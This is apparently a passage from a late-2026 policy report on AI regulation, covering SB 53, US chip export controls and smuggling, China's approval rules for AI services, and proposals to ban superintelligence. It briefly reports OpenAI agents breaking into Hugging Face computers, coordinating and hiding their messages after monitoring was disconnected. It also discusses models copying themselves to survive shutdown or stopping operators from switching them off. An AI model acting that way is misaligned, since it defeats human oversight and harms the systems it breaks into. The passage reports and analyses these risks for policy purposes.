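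Disclosure laws don't stop a developer from lowering its standards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It explained its reasons publicly, which is all SB 53 would require for such a change. Competitors, customers and legislators could object, but the state could not order Anthropic to restore the pledge.

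OpenAI also had a published framework when its agents attacked Hugging Face. AI Central's commentary points out that audits and incident reports don't specify how to build a sealed test environment or run a dangerous evaluation. An auditor might still have noticed that the company had disconnected its monitoring, especially if the audit covered internal testing, but SB 53 didn't require any outside review.

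The first official evidence should arrive in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services starts publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed and the attorney general does the same for employees' reports. Both summaries will combine reports and omit names, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them. A low count could mean that frontier models rarely caused serious trouble, or that most of it involved models or injuries below the law's thresholds.

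## Chip export controls and China's own AI rules

The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow Chinese AI. These controls limit the hardware Chinese developers can use to train models. The Chinese government reviews AI services before developers can release them to the public in China. Both policies have been in force since 2023 or earlier, so there is more evidence about their effects than about those of the AI Act or SB 53.

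### What the chip controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department used the same act against Anthropic in June 2026, but it has a much firmer basis for controlling chips, because they are physical products that cross a border. Products that need a licence for export to China include AI chips, the servers that contain them, many chipmaking machines, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. The controls also reach foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's best chips, so a rule limited to goods leaving the United States would achieve little.

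BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Some slower chips also need one if they pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could link many of them together. But TPP doesn't account for memory. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China with a TPP of only about 2,370, yet the H20 moves data to and from memory faster than the H100 does, which matters a great deal when running a trained model.

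### From the first controls to the remote-access rule

| Date | Change to the American controls |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sellers need licences to send advanced AI chips and many chip-making machines to China |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the limits to slower chips and to Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| December 2024 | BIS adds HBM |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later declines to enforce |
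| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence, until the government relents in July |
| December 2025 | The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

Nvidia redesigned its products after each of the first two rules. The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia lowered that speed and sold China the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. BIS dropped the data-speed criterion in 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

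The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone much further by limiting chip exports to most of the world. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in the rule's middle tier, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could have imported up to 790 million TPP of advanced chips between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the controls on China itself by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 was the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for sale there, with nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and buyers had to keep unauthorised outsiders from using the chips remotely, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing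 Export Control Landscape* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped by then. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

Chinese companies could also use the best chips by renting them. The 2023 rule prohibited exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but did not mention renting out computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers.

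BIS (2026) released a rule against this practice on 15 November, and it took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. That limit equals about 760 H100s, based on the chip's TPP rating. Running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed for three months, they would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 needed in 2024. The rule therefore leaves room for small experiments and everyday business use but not for training a frontier model.

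Data centres that already rent out more than this have 90 days to get a licence, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, unless a company headquartered in the US will use them.

The remote-access rule has a weaker legal basis than the older controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that renting out computing power is not an export. The rule is hard to reconcile with that advice, as is the June order against Anthropic. BIS now maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. A data centre facing a penalty for an old contract could cite the earlier advice in its defence.

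### Smuggling and enforcement

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. One started from indictments and news reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each was likely to sell. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which the researchers put between 10% and 80%. Known allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though prosecutors have not proved most of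 them in court.

Two cases account for most of that figure. The US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers to a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia processors than inspectors could find in its data centres. Trade records also suggest diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

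Chinese law does not prohibit the resale of these chips, so American officials have to stop them before they arrive, which can take a long time. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

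### The three bills in the defence package

Congress was close to writing stricter chip export controls into law in early December 2026. On 3 December, the last committee chair whose consent was needed agreed to put three bills into the annual defence authorization act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on the final package, but it has passed a defence act every year for decades.

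For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, and of anything comparable. Lau and colleagues describe a revised text from November as a permanent ban, so the length may have changed in negotiation. The act would also restrict remote access, giving the November rule the statutory support it lacks. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or otherwise monitoring the inventory. The chip industry called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in the week of the agreement Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to install its own location software.

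The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls directly on the allies' companies. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Under the final text, allied companies could service restricted machines already in China only with American permission.

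The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House helped word two of the bills without endorsing them. Support grew in November after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed.

### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including smuggled chips and those China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. These figures count chips by location, so they leave out the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

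The controls cannot explain the whole difference. American private investment in AI is 23 times China's, according to a Stanford University report covered by The Next Web (2026), so even with free trade, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American companies. The smuggling is better evidence that the controls have an effect, because buyers would not pay a large premium for illegal chips if they could get enough legally.

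Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. A company has some reason to blame a foreign government for its weaknesses, but DeepSeek had little to gain from telling customers that its model knew less.

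More recently, Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, reportedly postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes this to Reuters and links it to the crackdown on rented computing power. This is one of the few reported cases of an American restriction delaying particular Chinese models.

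China's domestic production is growing quickly from a low level. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the country's main source of new AI computing power.

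Chip counts overstate Huawei's progress. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips are much slower, so their combined computing power equals that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If the 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for China had all been H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, they would have matched the computing power of Huawei's expected 2026 output.

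The main bottleneck in China's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei has relied on HBM that it stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in afterwards, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, also cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's supplier does. Epoch AI does not expect China to build versions of those machines until after 2030.

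### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed the frontier in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months, depending on the date and the test. In April CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a later estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025.

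When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the race as level. On a broader index, however, Kimi K3 ranked third at its release and fell to ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released newer models, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also describes a large deficit in writing exploits, though CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

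Percentages can make the gap between US and Chinese models look smaller than it is. In October the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year. On the test used, a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. Both scores are fairly close to the maximum of 100, which leaves little room for a difference to show. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's.

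By late November, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that difference came from a change in the index's methods. Tom's Hardware suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months.

A lag of several months is substantial at the current pace. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks about a fifth as long. But a steady eight-month lag also means that Chinese developers are improving as fast as American ones, and the controls have so far not prevented this.

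### Substitution, copying and more efficient methods

Some critics think the controls have helped China in the long run by forcing it to build its own industry. Writing in Townhall, a former congressman compares them with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American parts, advertised them as free of American restrictions, and took business from American companies. He argues that Huawei is now gaining customers in the same way, while Nvidia loses revenue it could spend on research.

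The satellite comparison works less well for chips, because European satellite makers could already obtain or make most of what they needed, while Huawei still needs foreign memory and chipmaking machines, which the controls also cover. China was also trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 even when the United States allowed them, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. So more American sales might not have kept Huawei small. The satellite example may be a better warning about the Match Act, since ASML and its Japanese competitors could respond to American pressure by redesigning their machines to avoid American parts.

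The shortage has encouraged Chinese developers to get more from each chip. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives two examples from running models: handling many users' requests in one batch, and using separate machines to read a prompt and write the answer. The same article reports that DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips delayed its next model, and that the company still ran most of its service on Western hardware. Only two of the Chinese models counted in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) had been trained on Chinese chips.

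DeepSeek publishes many of its efficient methods, and an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too, so the controls may have slightly sped up AI development in the United States.

In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If the agencies are right, the small gap in test scores between Chinese and American models partly reflects American research and computing power, and is weaker evidence of what China could do alone.

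The controls have probably slowed Chinese frontier AI by some months. They made computing power scarce, and Chinese developers attribute delays and weaknesses to that scarcity. No public study separates the controls' effect from the effects of lower investment, smuggling, rented chips and distillation. A plausible drawback is that the controls push China to replace foreign chips with its own sooner, but for now Huawei makes far too few chips to make up for those China cannot buy.

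### China's rules for public AI services

Chinese developers also have to follow their own government's AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued Interim Measures for generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to companies whose services generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

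Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC. Chinese law calls this a filing, but in practice it works as prior approval, because officials test the model themselves and can hold up the application. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model usually needs only a simpler registration with the local authorities.

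A 2024 technical standard, which the government later made a national standard, sets out what the assessment involves. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of those it should not answer, and no more than 5% on a list of those it should. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. The developer must also check samples of its training data and discard any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content.

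After launch, the provider is responsible for what the service generates. Content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state or threaten national unity. If illegal content appears, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Since September 2025, services have also had to put visible labels on certain AI-generated content and hidden marks in file data, and social media platforms have had to look for those marks.

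China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules and monitoring risks, but it does not create a new approval requirement for models. In December 2025 the CAC also published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which would require the chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not.

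The Interim Measures do not cover most AGI development, because they exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company therefore does not need this approval to train a model of any size, use it internally to design the next one, or sell it only abroad. No Chinese rule uses a compute threshold like those in the AI Act and SB 53. Laws on personal data and copyright still apply to training. Research ethics rules from 2023 also require committees to review some projects, and outside experts must then conduct a second review for certain algorithms and highly autonomous systems.

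The stricter first draft of the Interim Measures required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave developers three months to retrain a model that had produced prohibited content. China's regulators were also worried about falling behind, and after companies and academics objected, the CAC dropped the deadline and softened the accuracy requirement. The final text included a commitment to encourage innovation.

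### Fast progress under prior approval

Approval delayed some products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, five and a half months later. An AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that it had failed its first assessment without a clear explanation and had spent months guessing and adjusting.

The market grew large despite the delays. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing, and by October 2026 the Chinese market had more than 1,100 large language models, according to the Business Times. Chinese models also improved as fast as American ones while these rules applied. A government can evidently require approval for public AI services without stopping rapid progress in the models behind them.

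China's approval system offers weaker support for licensing frontier models than it may appear to. Developers need approval only after training a model, and they can continue their research while they wait. The 2024 standard lets companies assess important updates themselves, so they don't face a full review each time. Officials mainly examine a model's outputs, and developers can often fix a failure by adding a filter. A licence that required proof that a model could not escape its developer's control might take far longer to get, because nobody has a reliable test for that. Chinese models might also have advanced faster without the rules.

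China's AI rules have changed what companies build. When DeepSeek's R1 became popular worldwide in January 2025, users found that its app would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Some of the censorship was in the app, but some was in the model itself, and the American company Perplexity retrained a copy of the model to remove it. Chinese developers have had to clean training data, block keywords and teach models to give approved answers.

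Chinese developers have had less legal reason to work on the dangers that concern AGI researchers. The 2024 standard covers 31 risks but has no separate test for whether a model can help make biological weapons or escape human control. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is voluntary. DeepSeek's models resist jailbreaks poorly, which suggests that strict review of political content does not by itself produce strong safeguards against other misuse.

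### The argument that regulation hands China the lead

Opponents of American AI regulation often argue that it would let China overtake the United States. After Kimi K3's release, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition.

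Dario Amodei, who wants AI to advance more slowly, makes a more careful version of the argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. That lead is only months long. If AI can soon improve itself, whoever is ahead then might gain a permanent advantage, including in hacking and weapons. If only American companies slowed down, the same dangerous technology would still be built, but by a government that Americans cannot vote out or sue.

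How much this counts against a law depends on the size and kind of delay. Suppose American developers lead by seven months. A single 30-day review would use up about one month of the lead. A rule that cut their speed to 80% of its former level, while Chinese developers continued at full speed, would cost 0.2 months of lead every month:

7 ÷ 0.2 = 35 months until the lead disappears

If US research ran at half speed, the country's lead would last 14 months. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long research slowdown than against a short delay or a requirement to publish documents. There is little sign that SB 53 or the AI Act has reduced the US lead.

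Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes three assumptions behind the call to deregulate. He argues that AI leads don't last, that good regulation need not slow innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes every country less secure. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a supporter of deregulation could use the same figure to argue that any delay is too risky. Abiri's argument about leads is strongest if capabilities continue to spread within months. It would fail if one country reached self-improving AI first and used it to stop others from catching up, which nobody has yet been able to test.

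Qian objects that the argument has no stopping point. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody could give her a number. She also thinks they overrate China's other strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot turn the extra power into AI without enough chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. These comparisons suggest that China would not suddenly speed up if the United States slowed down, though it might still catch up by continuing at its present speed.

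Amodei and Townhall's commentator both cite competition with China, but they disagree about chip export controls. Amodei wants strict controls because a longer lead gives American companies more time for safety, while the commentator opposes further controls. Epoch AI's production figures support Amodei's position for the next few years, since Huawei could not replace the computing power that stricter controls would take away.

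China might also slow down if the United States did. Its officials have warned about AI's threats to security, and its government has held back products for political reasons, but neither shows that it would limit research to match American restraint. Governments could try to secure such limits through a treaty.

Later American releases might also cause Chinese developers to fall behind, to the extent that they rely on distilling the newest American models. A review that delayed release but not internal use could therefore slow the progress of public models in both countries without much reducing the American lead in research.

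## Proposals to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the United States to ban superintelligence and then persuade other countries to do the same. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further than the FRONTIER Act, which would let developers build any model unless officials found an imminent danger. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, have drafted an international agreement under which the United States and China would stop developing superintelligence at the same time.

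### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would also ban acquiring or distributing it.

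The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, this means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure the EU's AI Act uses. The pause would start immediately and last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

That threshold covers some fairly old models, including the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. A university that adapted this Llama model for medical research might therefore count as working on an advanced system, while one that adapted DeepSeek-V3 would not. Companies could apparently keep selling their existing models. But developers often fix a model's faults by training it further, so without an exemption for safety fixes, the pause might stop them from repairing a model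 that millions of people use.

The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could build a department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, for example. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, two and a half years after the law passed. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and having it write lenient rules, while one who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

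After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The company would thus need approval both before development and before release, whereas China's rules require it only before a public launch. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

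The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate proposal, is named for the power to shut down a system that has already been built, whereas a ban is meant to stop anyone from building it. A shutdown power restricts developers much less, because they can continue their research as long as nothing goes wrong. But it works only if people notice the danger in time and the system is still on computers they control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach in July. A model that had copied itself to other computers by then would survive a shutdown at the company.

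Under the bill, company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could seize assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. Sanders and Casar, in their summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

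The Senate bill is S. 5493 and the House bill is H.R. 10538. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that both were still in committee after the November elections. Like the FRONTIER Act, they will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Casar and Sanders said in September that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, which they have since done. But President Trump told the United Nations that month that "we will only encourage superintelligence". If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

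### Whether the ban would cover AGI

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces the later press release. In every version, a system is illegal if it meets either of two tests.

| Version | Performance test | Danger test |
|---|---|---|
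| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Press release, 23 September | "Exceeds" human performance "across most domains" | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
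| Introduced bill, as Stan describes it | Beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The first version would have banned AGI, because it covered systems that only matched people. It also covered any system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach that level. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News describes the introduced bill as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which agrees with Stan's account.

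The change may matter less than it seems. A computer can usually work faster than a person and run many copies of a program. If performance includes speed or cost, a model only as skilled as a good accountant would outperform the accountant, and AGI would be illegal again. The sponsors could prevent this by specifying that only the quality of the work counts.

They would also need to specify which humans they mean. An average adult cannot draft a contract, diagnose a rare disease or translate Korean, so a model can beat that person in many fields without being exceptional in any. Beating the best specialist in most fields is a far higher standard. The table applies both versions of the performance test to the leading models of December 2026, counting only work a person could do at a computer. The answers are judgements, since no court has considered either wording.

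| Whom the model must match or beat | "Match or exceed" across a broad range | "Exceed" in most domains |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Almost certainly covered | Probably covered |
| A skilled professional in each field | Probably covered | Uncertain |
| The best specialist in each field | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The middle row is uncertain largely because models are unreliable. Their time horizons measure the length of tasks they complete only half the time, and few employers would keep a professional who failed that often. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that on the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new Astra model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor would quote that statement. If the domains included physical work such as plumbing and nursing, current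 models would be further from covering "most" of them.

The danger test would be even harder to apply, because nobody can safely check whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try. The Hugging Face agents showed they could coordinate, hide their messages and break into other computers. Those are some of the necessary skills, but having them is far from showing that the agents could defeat a government. The first version's reference to "undermining" the US government was even broader, and might have covered a model that wrote effective propaganda.

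Another provision of the bill might affect existing models sooner. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Almost any modern chatbot can deceive people if a user asks it to play a liar, so the provision, read literally, could cover most of the market. According to Tom's Guide, the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and Stan reports that the official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Whether such a characteristic is a warning sign or a crime matters a great deal, because the penalty could be 20 years in prison. In the sponsors' first summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could correct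 a model instead of destroying it.

An earlier Senate bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), avoided some of these problems by counting a system as superintelligence only if it has all of the listed characteristics. The system must match or exceed people in most tasks, and be able to work autonomously for long periods and change itself in ways that could escape human control. A system that answered questions very well but could not act without supervision would fall outside that definition, but the Sanders and Casar bill would ban it. The 2025 bill needed less precision, though, because it would have required developers to take part in a government testing programme rather than banning their product.

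Trump has added to the confusion by ordering his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. The order wouldn't change the bill's meaning, because the bill has its own definition.

### The draft international agreement from MIRI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose limiting the training and research that might produce superintelligence, so that inspectors would not have to recognise the finished system. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition, with a new technical body to monitor it.

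| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No report needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report the run in advance and accept monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are very low by current standards. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and would need monitoring. DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the maximum. Further training has a lower limit because a developer could otherwise take an existing powerful model and improve it a great deal with reinforcement learning while staying below 10^24 operations. People could continue to use existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

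To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would also watch chip factories, so that new chips went straight to approved sites. The cut-off of 16 chips leaves out ordinary computers and small research machines. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. If 16 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they would need about five years to reach the maximum:

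10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

The same machines would pass 10^22 in about 18 days, so somebody could secretly train a model large enough to require a report. The draft leaves this gap because a model that small is unlikely to be dangerous with present methods.

However, better methods would eventually make a dangerous model possible below any fixed limit, so the technical body could lower the thresholds. The draft also prohibits work on better AI chips, as well as research that would make frontier training more efficient, spread it across ordinary computers or find an alternative to current machine learning. These prohibitions are probably its most intrusive part. They would end or at least redirect the careers of many scientists and engineers, and in the United States they would raise the same free-speech problem as classifying AI research.

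Verification would require several methods. In the monitored facilities, inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared computation to check that the owner described it accurately. Research is much harder to observe, since a few people can do it with a whiteboard. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, whistleblower protections, intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections to detect it.

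Members of the agreement would not sell AI chips to countries outside it, and would put economic pressure on those countries to join. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, destroy its data centres by force. They could take the same measures against a member that cheated. The United Nations Charter generally forbids countries from attacking each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The United States and China can each veto that authorisation, so it would be easier to obtain if they agreed, though Russia, Britain and France can veto it too.

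The agreement would have no end date. MIRI wants the halt to last until people can develop superintelligence without catastrophic risk, but there is no accepted test for when that would be possible, and members could argue about it for decades. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to show that it could not go on to build a dangerous system, and afterwards it would face the measures against non-members.

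### A comparison with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles

Arms-control treaties are the draft's main precedents, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is among the most encouraging. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each country kept inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory for 13 years. Sanders cites the same history when people tell him China would never cooperate. He told the Associated Press that Reagan, an "arch-conservative", understood that he had to negotiate with a communist.

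The treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections when both fear the alternative. Its success also depended on the weapons it covered. Missiles are large, their range can be measured, and they have no civilian use. AI chips are also physical objects, and they come from a few factories, so they are easier to control than software. But there are millions of them, and a chip that trains a prohibited model can also run a hospital's scheduling system. Destroying a missile removes the threat it posed, but a developer who deletes a model can keep a copy on a few hard drives.

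The superpowers also gave up fairly little under the 1987 INF Treaty, because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A government that stopped AI development could not be sure of having a fallback if the other side cheated. In 2014, the United States first publicly accused Russia of building a missile the treaty prohibited, and in 2019 it withdrew, which ended the treaty. Five years of argument did not cause a disaster in that case, but it could be far too long if the violation were a secret training run.

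### The case for prohibition

Supporters of a ban think superintelligence is a danger that people could not correct afterward. Most safety rules come from experience. After a plane crash, engineers study the cause and regulators change the rules, which makes the next aircraft safer. A system that could outthink its operators might prevent them from switching it off or changing it, so they might not get a second attempt. Liability would not help either, because nobody could collect damages after such a failure. If that is right, developers should prove that they can control superintelligence before they build it, and they are nowhere near being able to.

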